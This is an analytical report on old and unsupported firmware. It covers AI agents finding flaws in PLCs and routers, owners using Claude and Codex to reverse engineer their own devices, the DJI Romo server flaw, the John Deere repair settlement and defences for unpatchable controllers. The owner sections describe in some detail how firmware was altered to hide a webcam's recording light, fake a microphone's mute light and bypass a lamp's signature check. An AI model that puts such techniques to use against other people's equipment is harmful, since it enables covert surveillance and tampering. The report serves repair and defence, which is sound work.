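Rehosting works less well on firmware in which the operating system and everything else form a single program. FirmCure replaces the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a ready-made one that suits the emulator, and leaves the other programs in place. This is not possible when there is no separate kernel to replace. HALucinator, an earlier tool for real-time firmware, replaces the functions that control hardware with software substitutes. According to Hong and colleagues, this approach fails when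 the firmware accesses the hardware directly.

The processors differ as well. All five processor types in the FirmCure test were versions of ARM or MIPS, which also accounted for about 90% of the images on which FirmPilot succeeded. Of the OT products that Wetzels and colleagues studied, 36% used PowerPC or SuperH. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test set may underrepresent rare processors and proprietary file formats. Hong and colleagues write that FirmCure could easily be adapted to industrial control systems, but did not try it.

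Rehosting a PLC would need a different test of success from rehosting a router. A working web page is a sensible goal for a router because attackers often get in through the web interface. On a PLC, the engineering protocol matters at least as much, and the firmware may not run normally without sensor readings and input modules that respond on time. An emulator that gets the timing wrong could trigger the watchdog or hide a flaw that would appear on the real controller.

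There is therefore little evidence that AI agents can find new flaws in an old PLC as cheaply as in a router. Claude did read real-time firmware in the Forescout experiment, but the flaw was already known and an expert helped. Stronger models would probably need less help, but they would still need either a way to run the firmware or a controller to test on.

### What defenders can do with the same tools

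Manufacturers are in the best position to use these systems on old products. They have test devices and usually the source code, so they can check a suspected flaw faster than an outsider, and they can issue an update. They may still want to analyze the finished firmware, because it can include software from suppliers who never shared their source code. At FirmHive's rates, searching 100 old firmware images would take 230 hours of running time, cost about $1,700, and produce roughly 3,700 suspected flaws for the manufacturer to check.

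A narrower search gives more manageable results. When Zhang and colleagues used FirmHive to look only for built-in passwords and other sensitive data, it took 36 minutes per image and reported about ten items. But a search that finds nothing does not prove a product is safe. When the researchers repeated the full search on the same firmware, any two runs typically shared only about three-quarters of their combined results.

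Operators can also use firmware analysis to find out what software is inside a device they already own, such as Nucleus in a WAGO controller. In the same tests, FirmHive identified an average of 28.5 third-party components per image, compared with 9.7 for the next best arrangement of agents. It took 1.4 hours and used 5.7 million tokens, at a cost of about $6. An owner with such a list could look up known flaws without waiting for the manufacturer to work out which products contain the affected components.

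However, the list might contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found 82% of FirmHive's results correct in a sample covering all five of its tasks, but gave no separate figure for components. A wrong version number could lead an owner to worry about a nonexistent flaw or overlook a real one. Components are probably also harder to identify in real-time firmware, where a supplier's code is mixed with the rest of the code.

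After a suspected attack, investigators want to know whether somebody altered a controller's firmware. If they have a clean copy of the same version, they can compare the two files without AI to see whether anything changed. Working out what the changes do is harder, and an agent could help by explaining the altered functions. None of the papers discussed here tested this on tampered firmware. If investigators suspect that the controller might return a clean copy instead of the firmware it is running, they would also have to read the firmware directly from the chip.

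PLC-BinX, by Jia and colleagues, is a more specific tool for control programs. It uses classifiers trained for the purpose instead of AI agents, and it does not look for flaws. It is meant for investigators, because attackers rarely leave a malicious program's source code behind and the compiled version on the controller may be the only evidence. The researchers tested PLC-BinX on 2,431 programs compiled from 729 originals with four toolchains, and compared it with an earlier classifier, PLCEmbed.

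| Task | PLCEmbed precision | PLC-BinX precision |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the toolchain | 91.6% | 100% |
| Identify the program's function, out of 22 | 5.1% | 51.4% |

This is a large improvement on PLCEmbed. The engineer's own logic is still difficult to isolate, because it takes up only two or three functions in a compiled program, among roughly 400 to 1,200 that the toolchain adds. PLC-BinX finds the relevant functions partly by their names, which an attacker could change. It did worst on programs made with the widely used CODESYS package, with a precision of 34%. All the test programs were for ARM processors, none was malicious, and Jia and colleagues report no computing costs. An investigator could use the tool to decide where to look first, but not to determine reliably what an intruder had changed.

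Finding a new flaw helps defenders only if the manufacturer can fix it or owners can shield the device. The owner of an older WAGO controller may already have isolated it because of the twelve flaws from 2021. Finding a thirteenth would change little for that owner, but it would give attackers another way into controllers that other owners have left exposed.

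## Owners who reverse engineer their own devices

When a manufacturer stops supporting a product, its owners can replace it or try to maintain it themselves. In 2026 several people used AI agents to repair, update or take control of equipment they owned, including routers, an old PC, computer accessories and a robot vacuum. None of the equipment was industrial, but a plant would need to do similar work to keep an old PLC usable without its manufacturer's help. Two of the owners also found ways to spy on people through the devices.

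### New software for Apple's AirPort routers

Apple discontinued its AirPort Wi-Fi routers in 2018. Owners need Apple's AirPort Utility program to change a network name or password because the routers have no browser-based settings page. MacRumors' *Apple Dropping AirPort Utility From the App Store With iOS 27* (2026) reported that Apple no longer guaranteed the program would work on iOS 27 or macOS 27 and would stop offering it to new users. They would keep running, but an owner with only new Apple devices might be unable to change the routers' settings. Some readers said they would keep an old Mac to run the program.

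According to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), macOS 27 also removed the file-sharing protocol used for backups by the Time Capsule, an AirPort router with a built-in backup disk. The Eclectic Light Company's *Deprecations and removals from Golden Gate* (2026) mentions that James Chang and others had solved this by running newer file-sharing software on the Time Capsule itself.

*You Bought It, They Bricked It* (Humphries, 2026) describes how Jack Tigar Humphries used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.5, to build a replacement for Apple's AirPort Utility. Codex first tried to reconstruct the source code from Apple's program. This was inefficient, because much of the program only draws windows and buttons, and the reconstructed code was hard to verify.

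Humphries then operated Apple's program by hand while recording the screen, the state of the program's controls and the network traffic. Codex used the timing to match each action to the messages it produced. The messages were encrypted, so Codex also examined parts of Apple's software to learn how to read them. It then wrote a new program, repeated each recorded task with it, and compared the new program's messages with those from Apple's. This took about 870 rounds and produced about 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

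The comparison sometimes missed differences that affected the router. Codex once split a group of settings into three messages, while Apple's program had sent them in one. It classified the two versions as equivalent, but the router rejected the new one. Software that worked on a Time Capsule failed on an older AirPort Express, which uses an earlier version of the protocol, so Humphries bought four more devices. Some experiments left routers needing a physical reset, and others made them broadcast poorly secured Wi-Fi networks.

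The finished program worked on six models with four firmware versions. It can set up a router, change the same settings as Apple's program, erase a disk and install firmware signed by Apple. Humphries could not test one common type of broadband login and tried only a small fraction of the possible network settings. The program appears to be the same one that is now available as open source. Tao of Mac's *AirPort Utility* describes the open-source program as a beta version, with some devices and features still untested.

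### Four to five days instead of months

Humphries estimates that repeating this work with the finished method would take a person four to five days, and expects that manual reverse engineering would take months. Nobody rebuilt the program without AI for comparison. The four to five days exclude the time Humphries spent developing the method, which the paper does not report. Codex also had some help from earlier public work on the older protocol.

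"Months" may be too high for the protocol alone, since Forescout estimated two person-weeks at most for one proprietary protocol. But Humphries did a much larger job, recovering two versions of an encrypted protocol and rebuilding a complete program around them.

At $150 an hour, four to five eight-hour days would cost $4,800 to $6,000. The project also used billions of tokens, which would cost about $1,000 per billion at the rate Heelan paid. Buying a new router would be cheaper for one household. But owners who share their work can spread its cost, as attackers do. If the work cost $8,000 in total and 1,000 owners used the result, each owner's share would be $8, and the effort per further device (m in the cost formula) would be little more than installing a program.

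### Missing knowledge and missing authority

Anyone writing a replacement program needs to know which messages the device accepts, and the program needs the authority to make the device act on them. Humphries argues that AI can help work out these messages, because the evidence is in the original software, the network traffic and the device's behavior. Authority may depend on a key, a credential or a server that only the manufacturer controls. If the device acts only with the approval of a server that no longer exists, knowing every message doesn't help.

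The AirPort owners lacked only knowledge, since they already had their routers' passwords and a program on the same network could control the routers without going through Apple. By contrast, Revolv's $299 smart-home hubs all stopped working when Nest shut down the online service they needed. Spotify disabled all its $90 Car Thing music players and told their owners to recycle them. Humphries uses these cases to show how much power manufacturers have, but did not test whether AI could have rescued either product.

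Sometimes a device contains the key its owner needs, as Bishop Fox's firewall did. iClarified's *AirPort Express Reverse Engineered, Private Key Obtained* (2011) describes how the developer James Laird extracted a private key that Apple's system required, because he wanted an ordinary computer to receive music as an AirPort Express does. He opened the device's glued case, copied the memory and found the key there. An owner cannot extract the key that signs firmware if the manufacturer keeps it and gives the device only what it needs to check signatures.

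An owner needs no credentials to access many old PLCs, such as an S7-300 without a password. If Siemens' engineering software became unavailable, the owner could keep using the S7-300 with programs built on Snap7.

Humphries proposes that when a manufacturer ends support for a product, control should pass to its owner. The manufacturer could leave the device able to work locally, release the information and authority that replacement software needs, or let the owner choose a new controller for the device to trust. If it offers none of these, Humphries wants buyers to be told, before they pay, how long support will last and which functions may disappear when it ends.

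The proposal does not require free service forever, and it exempts products that really depend on a continuing outside service. Manufacturers would not have to publish credentials shared by many devices. A published protocol with no authentication would help intruders as much as owners, so each device could have its own owner key or require somebody to be physically present before it accepts a new controller.

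Humphries concludes that disabling such hardware is becoming "a business choice rather than a technical necessity". The AirPort project supports this for devices that can work without the manufacturer's servers, but it is only one project, and Humphries had the original program and several devices to test against. Being able to control a device also doesn't mean being able to maintain it. Heise's *Next macOS turns off Time Capsule support* notes that AirPort devices no longer get updates, even for serious security flaws. Humphries' program can install firmware Apple has already signed, but it can't produce a new version. Fixing a flaw in the firmware requires modifying it, which is riskier and may be impossible if the device checks signatures. Owners of locked farm equipment have faced similar restrictions and turned to repair law.

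### Repairing a PC's firmware

In August 2026, Doug Brown described using Claude Opus 5 to fix a bug in the BIOS (the firmware that starts a PC) of a 2008 motherboard. The board officially supported 4 GB of memory but ran well with 8 GB, except that it froze whenever Brown opened the BIOS settings. He had noticed the bug about seven years earlier and given up on it in 2021.

Brown gave Claude a copy of the BIOS and described the problem. About half an hour later, Claude had an explanation and a corrected version. The fault was in a routine that converted each memory module's size to text by dividing it by ten. The result had to fit into a space that could only hold numbers up to 255. A 2,048 MB module gave 204, which fit, but a 4,096 MB module gave 409, so the processor stopped with an error.

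The explanation was right, but the corrected version disabled the computer. When Brown reported this, Claude took six minutes to find that it had moved parts of the BIOS that had to stay in place. It wrote another version in ten minutes. Before Brown installed this version, Claude simulated the changed routine and checked that the BIOS could unpack the new file.

To get the dead board running again, Brown had to lift a pin of the memory chip with a soldering iron, connect an external programming device and restore the original BIOS from a backup. The second version then worked. To avoid ruining a controller, as Forescout did, an owner of industrial equipment would need a backup and a tested way of restoring it before letting an AI agent change any firmware.

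Brown guesses that finding the fault by hand would have taken weeks, but adds that a BIOS expert might already know about it. Again, no comparison supports the guess. Brown had left the fault alone for years, which is better evidence that AI made a difference. The computer was worth so little that even a few days of expert work would have made no economic sense.

People are more likely to write about repairs that succeed, so these accounts may give too favorable an impression. *Plugging Things In to See What Happens* (Christian, 2026) describes an attempt to use AI to revive a Kobo e-reader, which got as far as its lock screen, but the problem remained unresolved. One version of the startup software could communicate with a computer but not with the e-reader's storage, while the other could read the storage but offered no way to repair it. The attempt also included about 90 minutes of work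 on the wrong firmware.

### Five devices on a desk

In *Everything I own, owned*, Schlarp used Claude Opus 5 to apply the same method to five computer accessories. TechRadar identifies Schlarp as an Amazon security engineer. Claude usually started with the manufacturer's firmware and update program, and it could communicate with the real device. Schlarp asked it to document the firmware, write a new update program and look for hidden functions. At first, Schlarp let Claude interact with the devices only in ways that would not alter them.

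| Device | Claude's working time | Prompts | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | altered firmware that keeps the recording light off |
| ASUS gaming monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | control from Linux; no protection against altered firmware |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | new settings and updates from Linux; mute light can give a false signal |
| Elgato Cam Link 4K video adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | working update program; no protection against altered firmware |
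| Elgato Key Light Mini | 2.4 hours | 10 | signed updates, but a way around the signature check |

The work took 13 hours and 98 prompts in total, spread over two weeks of evenings. The hours count only the time Claude was working, and Schlarp does not give a price or say how long a person would have needed. Many of the prompts only told Claude to continue. Schlarp started the work on the video adapter before going to bed and had a working update program by morning. Schlarp has professional experience in security, so the study does not show how far a beginner would have got.

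The practical gains were modest. ASUS offers its monitor control software for Windows, but Schlarp uses Linux, and Claude's script made the monitor's existing functions available there. Schlarp had started the monitor project because of a recurring message about cleaning the pixels. Claude found the part of the firmware that displays the message and worked out how to disable it, but Schlarp has not yet dared to install the change on an expensive monitor. *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* describes a separate project, in which Schlarp worked on moving the driver for an old touchscreen table to modern Windows without any earlier experience of that kind of programming.

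The security findings were more serious. Schlarp installed altered firmware on the webcam and confirmed that its green light stayed off during recording. The camera still visibly raises its head when it starts, so a watchful owner might notice. On the microphone, software can disable the mute control and make the mute light show "muted" when the microphone is live, and the reverse. The microphone's login gave little protection, because the password for each level of access was the name of that level.

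Only the Key Light Mini, a Wi-Fi lamp, had signed updates. It checked the signature when installing an update but not when starting up. Signing is meant to let only the manufacturer change the firmware, but Claude found a flaw that let anybody on the same Wi-Fi network switch off the check. Schlarp then proved it by installing firmware with a changed device name.

The other four devices had no meaningful protection against altered firmware, but five items from one person's desk are not a representative sample. Schlarp also reports, without giving details, taking control of a Dell display and achieving remote code execution on an Eaton backup power supply. Schlarp shared the findings on the five accessories with their manufacturers.

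### The same work for an owner and an intruder

An owner who disliked the webcam's light and a spy who wanted to hide a recording would use identical firmware to turn the light off. Both would have to learn how the camera accepts updates and which part of the firmware controls the light. Nothing in the altered file shows its purpose before somebody uses it, so an AI agent that helps to make it has only the user's word.

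Ownership matters more in practice. Brown could take the board apart, and Humphries could reset a router that had stopped responding. Either could ruin a device without harming anyone else. To keep such work legitimate, Humphries also suggests that researchers work on devices whose owners agree, write new programs instead of distributing the manufacturer's code, leave authentication in place and report any flaws they find. A program that follows these rules can be widely shared without giving its users power over strangers' equipment; the AirPort program, for example, still needs the router's password.

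An intruder must first reach the device. To alter the webcam, the intruder must already control software on the computer it is plugged into. A web page can also reach the microphone if the user grants permission, and anyone on the lamp's Wi-Fi network can reach it. Once an intruder has access, the cost formula applies as it does to controllers.

Schlarp worries that malicious software could combine the two steps by spreading between computers, examining the accessories and industrial equipment attached to them, and using AI to write altered firmware for each device. Schlarp argues that this has not happened so far because attackers had to analyze each model separately and have the hardware for testing. An AI agent can now do much of the analysis, and software on an infected computer could test the altered firmware on the victim's own device, though a failed test could give the attack away.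 Schlarp cites no case of such an attack.

### The DJI Romo vacuums

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company, accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's robot vacuums while trying to steer a new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. Azdoufal used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote a remote-control program that identified itself with the vacuum's own access token. The servers accepted the token for about 7,000 vacuums.

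Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of Sean Hollister's article for The Verge, describes a live demonstration in which Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages in nine minutes. Azdoufal had access to more than 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. When Hollister provided the serial number of a colleague's device, Azdoufal's program correctly showed that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

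Azdoufal said the access had earlier included live cameras and microphones, and had tested this with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked camera and microphone access to other people's vacuums, but Azdoufal could still watch video from the Romo at home without entering its PIN.

The fault was in DJI's servers, not the firmware. The servers checked that a user was genuine but not which vacuums that user was allowed to see. DroneXL (2026) also attributes the access to missing controls on the server. DJI told The Verge that the connection between vacuum and server had always been encrypted, but this would not have helped, because encryption only keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit and the server itself was sending them to the wrong person. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists three security certifications for the Romo but does not specify whether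 any of them covered these permissions.

AI helped Azdoufal understand the protocol, but it did not create the fault, and a programmer could have found it without AI. Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that AI coding tools make such discoveries easier for people with less technical knowledge. This seems likely, since Azdoufal is not a security professional and was not looking for a flaw.

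A server fault can expose more devices at once than a firmware flaw, but it can also be easier to repair. To attack 7,000 PLCs, an intruder would have to find and connect to each one, and might need to port an exploit to several models. DJI's servers gave access to every connected vacuum at once, so m was close to zero. But DJI could also correct the fault for everybody by updating its servers, which it did on February 8 and 10. Vacuum owners, unlike PLC owners, did not have to install anything. The first update did not reach all the servers, however. About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the problem, Azdoufal showed that the problem remained.

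DJI says it discovered the fault itself in late January and that two researchers then reported it separately. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. In its own account, DJI reports no evidence that anybody misused customers' data. It was slightly less definite in its statement to The Verge, where it attributed nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions".

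Azdoufal appears to have meant well throughout, but the token for Azdoufal's own vacuum gave access to data that mostly belonged to strangers. Collecting messages from thousands of homes for a demonstration also went well beyond what steering one vacuum requires. Lichtenberg describes the reporting as responsible, but Azdoufal told The Verge about posting the discoveries online as they happened and not following the usual rules for reporting flaws, because following them might have left the fault open for longer.

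DJI has since given owners more local control. *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a Local Data Mode, announced in October, that lets the newer Romo 2 keep working offline. A vacuum in this mode should not be exposed to a fault like the one in February, and it is less likely to stop working if DJI closes its servers.

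## Repairing locked farm equipment: the John Deere settlement

The software needed to complete repairs on a John Deere tractor already exists, so a farmer with a broken one does not usually need to reverse engineer anything. Deere & Company gave the full version only to its authorized dealers. On July 8, 2026, the company agreed to supply farmers and independent mechanics with equivalent tools to settle a lawsuit by five states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. Copyright law separately restricts people from breaking software locks themselves, though it gives tractor owners more freedom to do so than PLC owners.

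### How software ties repairs to dealers

A large tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that monitor and control particular functions. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) counts 6.3 million of these units in about 1.8 million Deere farm machines in the United States. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolize repair services it did not directly provide. Deere settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the account of its practices below is the plaintiffs'.

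When something goes wrong, the machine shows a fault code. The dealers' program, Service ADVISOR, reads the code, tests the affected parts and clears the code after the repair. Farmers could buy a reduced version for $3,160 for the first year, but it gave less diagnostic information and could not install software on a control unit. The codes often left farmers unsure whether they needed a dealer. In 14 equipment families, the FTC counted 2,958 codes that only a dealer could resolve, and just 185 came with a message to contact one.

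Parts pairing is a further obstacle to repair. After fitting a new control unit, or certain sensors and valves, a mechanic has to download software from Deere's server and install it to complete the repair. A farmer could fit the right part and still have to wait for a dealer. Deere farm equipment worldwide received 1.8 million of these installations in the year to June 2023. The dealer's technician cannot change the software or see its source code, so the restriction is on who may install it.

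Dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024 and usually billed for travel time on field visits. At those rates, a four-hour repair with two hours of travel costs $780 to $1,200 before parts. Waiting for the repair can cost more, because a farmer may have only a few suitable days to plant or harvest, but the FTC does not estimate that cost. The consumer group US PIRG estimated in *Out to Pasture* (2023) that downtime cost American farmers about $3 billion a year. That estimate is very rough, because US PIRG campaigns for repair rights and based it on a survey of 53 farmers.

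### What Deere must supply

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out the settlement's terms. Deere must offer tools equivalent to its dealers' tools to anyone who owns or leases its farm equipment in the United States and to any independent repairer there. The order lists 27 functions and also covers any others that a machine needs to work as it did when it left the factory.

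| Deadline | Main functions |
|---|---|
| Date of the order | reading and clearing fault codes, tests, calibration, parts pairing, resetting electronic locks, restarting after an emissions shutdown |
| August 1, 2026 | installing software on certain older planters and air seeders |
| December 31, 2026 | repairs without an internet connection, most of the troubleshooting solutions written for dealers, machine health alerts |
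| 90 days after a supplier's approval | some functions for engines from one unnamed manufacturer |

The National Agricultural Law Center dates the order July 8 but notes that the settlement needs the court's approval. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, and there seems to be no later announcement that the judge signed the order. Deere promised to comply in the meantime.

Prices must be "fair and reasonable", which depends partly on what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson writes in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that this should stop Deere from pricing tools out of farmers' reach. According to the FTC, a Deere employee had described the price of the reduced version as "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers". Deere must also release new repair tools to everyone once more than half of its US dealer locations have them.

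The order lasts ten years, and a court can extend it if Deere violates it. Deere estimates that a combine lasts 17 years on average, so a typical combine bought in 2026 would still be in use about seven years after the order expires.

The order has no separate exception for security or safety, and the functions it lists include disabling and resetting immobilizers when a repair requires it. However, the tools can check the user's identity and permission to work on the machine, and Deere may require an independent mechanic to have the owner's consent. The order also covers restarting an engine that its pollution controls have restricted, but only in connection with a repair, and it does not authorize anyone to remove those controls. Under a general clause, Deere need not act inconsistently with any law, regulation or official guidance. Deere could presumably cite that clause in a later dispute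 about emissions or safety.

Farmers do not get source code or a right to alter the firmware. The listed functions include a customer support line and a way to search published solutions, but not the helpdesk where dealers submit new problems to Deere's engineers. In the terms Humphries used for the AirPort routers, Deere is giving farmers authority over the machine without much knowledge of its software. The order covers only agricultural equipment, and a separate lawsuit concerns Deere's construction and forestry machines.

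Deere had made similar promises in earlier memorandums with farm groups, but these had little or no means of enforcement, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024) notes that the state already required manufacturers to supply farmers with parts, tools and documentation, but the FTC alleges that Deere changed nothing there. The new order requires Deere to file a compliance report every 60 days until it has released all the tools, and once a year after that. A court can hold the company in contempt if it violates the order.

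Deere also agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a class action by farmers. The class may have more than 200,000 members, which would average less than $500 each. According to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026), Deere and the farmers agreed that the repair terms of the two settlements mean the same thing. The judge will hold a hearing on the class action on January 19, 2027.

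### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Deere argued in a 2015 filing with the US Copyright Office that a tractor buyer receives "an implied license for the life of the vehicle to operate the vehicle", as Hawking (2026) recounts in *John Deere's Right-to-Repair Saga Is Finally Over*. The filing opposed an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 mainly to prevent piracy of films, music and software.

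Section 1201 bans two things. The first is bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is such a work, so a farmer who breaks a lock to fix a tractor can violate this ban without copying anything for anyone else. The second is making, selling or sharing tools and services designed mainly to bypass such locks.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, decides which uses to exempt from the first ban. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the second. Since 2015 an exemption has covered repairs to vehicles, including farm machinery, despite Deere's objection. An owner can therefore break a tractor's lock to repair it, but a programmer who sells a tool for doing so may be breaking the law. The exemption does not excuse violations of other laws, such as those on emissions.

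The most recent decisions date from October 2024:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Repair and lawful modification of vehicles | renewed |
| Access to a vehicle's operating data | new exemption |
| Good-faith security research | renewed |
| Research into bias and other harmful behavior in AI models | refused |
| Repair of commercial and industrial equipment | granted only for retail food preparation equipment |

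The repair company iFixit and the advocacy group Public Knowledge made the last request, with PLCs among their main examples. The FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division supported the request. The Register found enough evidence of harm only for food equipment, such as the soft-serve ice cream machines that restaurants struggle to get repaired.

An owner who breaks the lock on a PLC to find or correct a security flaw may be doing good-faith research if the work is done safely, but no exemption specifically covers breaking the lock to repair a failed unit. Section 1201 also has permanent exceptions, including one for making programs work together, but their conditions are narrow. The firmware on many older PLCs is not encrypted, so reading it bypasses no lock, though a license agreement might still forbid it.

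The current exemptions expire in October 2027. If the Copyright Office is following the timetable of the previous round, it took petitions for the next round in the summer of 2026 and will hold hearings in the spring of 2027. Anyone seeking an exemption for PLCs would need better evidence that locks are preventing repairs.

### Does repair access weaken security?

Manufacturers of many products argue that wider access to repair tools helps attackers. A thief can use a tool that resets an immobilizer, and someone with a tool that installs software can use it on a machine they have no right to touch. Each additional user might also lose a password or leak the program. Advocates of repair reply that people who can buy an authorized tool have less reason to use a cracked one. Koebler (2017) reported in *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware* that farmers were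 already getting pirated Deere software from online forums. Pirated software could easily contain something harmful, and the manufacturer cannot update it or revoke access.

The manufacturers' concern has a precedent in car theft. In 2017 US prosecutors charged members of a Tijuana-based motorcycle club over the theft of about 150 Jeeps. The thieves used key codes from a restricted database to make duplicate keys, then used a handheld device to make each car accept its duplicate. Investigators traced some of the code requests to a dealership in Mexico. Repair access enabled these thefts, but the codes appear to have leaked from the authorized network, so keeping independent shops out would not have prevented the leak.

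Industrial cases support the same conclusion. The man who released sewage in Maroochy Shire had worked for the contractor that installed the controls, and he used its software. The Iranian-affiliated attackers who altered control programs in 2026 used manufacturers' engineering software. In both cases, attackers could misuse a legitimate service tool largely because the equipment accepted commands without properly checking who sent them. Withholding the tool would have helped only until somebody obtained a copy.

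Restricting repair has not made Deere's equipment secure either. In August 2022 a researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated full control of touchscreen consoles used in Deere tractors. The method required working directly on the circuit board, so it would be useful to an owner but hard to use against many farms. There seem to be no public reports of an attack on farm equipment through a repair tool that an owner or independent mechanic had obtained legitimately. This is only weak evidence that giving them such tools is safe, because until 2026 few owners or independent mechanics had one that could do much damage.

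The FTC's 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for restricting repair. In the Deere case, the FTC went further and called the company's environmental, safety and intellectual property concerns a pretext. It quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". It also noted that car and truck makers in the United States, and Deere itself in other countries, already enable independent repair. These examples are a reasonable argument against a total restriction, but they do not show that every function is equally safe to share.

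The risk probably depends more on how many machines an account can reach than on whether its user is a dealer. A mechanic with a cable can harm one tractor at a time. Some Deere machines also accept software wirelessly, and the order extends that function to owners and independent mechanics. A password stolen from a shop that serves fifty farms might expose all fifty, unless Deere requires someone at the machine to approve each change. A stolen dealer password could expose more. These are inferences from how the tools work, since neither kind of attack has been documented on farm equipment.

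### What AI changes for repair

No published project appears to have used AI agents to get around a tractor's software locks, so any cost estimate has to draw on work with other devices. Repeating Humphries' AirPort work would cost at least $4,800 in labor, far more than the $1,200 dealer visit it might save a farmer. The Danfoss test cost only about $76, but it relied on known flaws. Getting around a tractor's locks could cost any amount between these two, or the agents could fail to do it.

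Copyright law makes the one-off cost (F in the cost formula) especially important for farmers. Unlike the AirPort owners, a tractor owner who shares a tool for breaking Deere's locks risks violating the ban on such tools, so each farmer may have to bear the whole cost. If AI made the work cheap enough for one person, each farmer could make a tool under the vehicle exemption, and the ban on sharing would matter much less. It is an open question whether an AI company whose agent did the work would be providing an illegal service. A general-purpose agent is not designed mainly to break locks, which would help the company's case.

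Using AI does not change whether circumvention is lawful. The exemption covers a farmer who repairs a tractor with or without an AI agent's help, and the owner of a locked PLC still has no repair exemption.

If locks become easier to bypass, manufacturers may also build stronger ones, for example by keeping signing keys on their own servers. EU product security rules may lead them to do the same. While the order lasts, Deere must supply the means to reset its locks, so stronger ones would no longer give its dealers exclusive control of repairs. The settlement does not bind other manufacturers.

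The offline tools due by December 31 will be harder to protect. A laptop without an internet connection must hold whatever the tractor needs to accept a repair, and an AI agent could search the program for it, much as Claude recovered the key from Bishop Fox's firewall. Deere could limit the damage by making each authorization valid for only one machine and a short time. That would protect other farms better than trying to keep the program secret from farmers who have paid for it.

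Farmers may get help sooner from AI that Deere itself provides. The order requires the company to give owners any AI-enhanced search of manuals and diagrams that it gives dealers. A farmer who can look up a fault this way and then install the official software has little reason to break the lock.

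## Protecting equipment that will stay in service for decades

A controller installed this year may still be running a pump in the 2040s, and its owner should assume that by then anyone with a reason to understand its firmware will be able to. The most useful protections are therefore those that still work against an attacker who understands the firmware completely. Cryptographers have judged ciphers this way since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on keeping the system secret from the enemy. Unplugging the network cable meets this standard, but an undocumented protocol does not, and neither does the kind of firmware encryption that Claude undid for Bishop Fox.

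### A pumping station with a controller nobody can patch

Suppose a town of 1,700 people runs its pumping station with an older WAGO controller that has no update. A contractor connected the controller to a cellular modem so that the town's only operator could check the pumps from home. An attacker has a working exploit for the model and knows its firmware as well as WAGO's engineers do. The town can't remove the flaw, so it has to rely on compensating controls.

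US agencies have recommended much the same measures since May 2025, when CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy issued *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*. In January 2026, CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added principles for connecting OT safely, and the 2026 advisories build on both documents. The advice rests on investigations of past attacks and engineering judgment. Nobody seems to have compared plants that followed it with similar plants that did not.

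### Keeping attackers away from the controller

The town should first take the controller off the public internet, either by unplugging the modem or by moving it to a private cellular network, which the telephone company keeps separate from the internet. Either change stops attackers who find their targets by scanning, however well they know the firmware. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. Those attackers could not have changed the password on a controller they couldn't reach, so the case for disconnecting it is strong even without a controlled comparison.

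The work may take only a few hours, but the operator can no longer check the pumps from home. Some operators accept this. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association said he had deliberately kept internet-connected technology out of the wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

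An owner may also not know about every connection. CISA (2026) warned on July 30 that the targets included undocumented modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and that routine scans might miss. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes guidance that CISA published three weeks later on finding such devices. For a single station, the surest method is to open the cabinet and follow the cables.

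Taking the controller off the internet does not protect it from an intruder in the town's office network, like the one in Monterrey. The town needs a firewall between that network and the controller that allows only the traffic the pumps need. If the office only needs readings, a one-way gateway is stronger, because its hardware can send data out but cannot let any in. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA suggest such gateways for sending plant records to office systems. They cost more than a firewall and prevent remote control through the same link. Neither device protects against an infected laptop that a contractor plugs in on the controller's side.

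If the contractor needs remote access, the connection should go through a gateway that checks who is connecting, then opens a link to this PLC only. The gateway can require a second proof of identity and block repeated password guesses, which the old PLC cannot do. Forescout advises against shared passwords and remote connections that open the whole network to anyone who logs in.

An attacker who takes over the contractor's computer during a session can still reach the PLC through the gateway, and the gateway may have flaws of its own. But the town can patch or replace the gateway without stopping the pumps, which it cannot do with the PLC.

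### Limiting what an attacker can change

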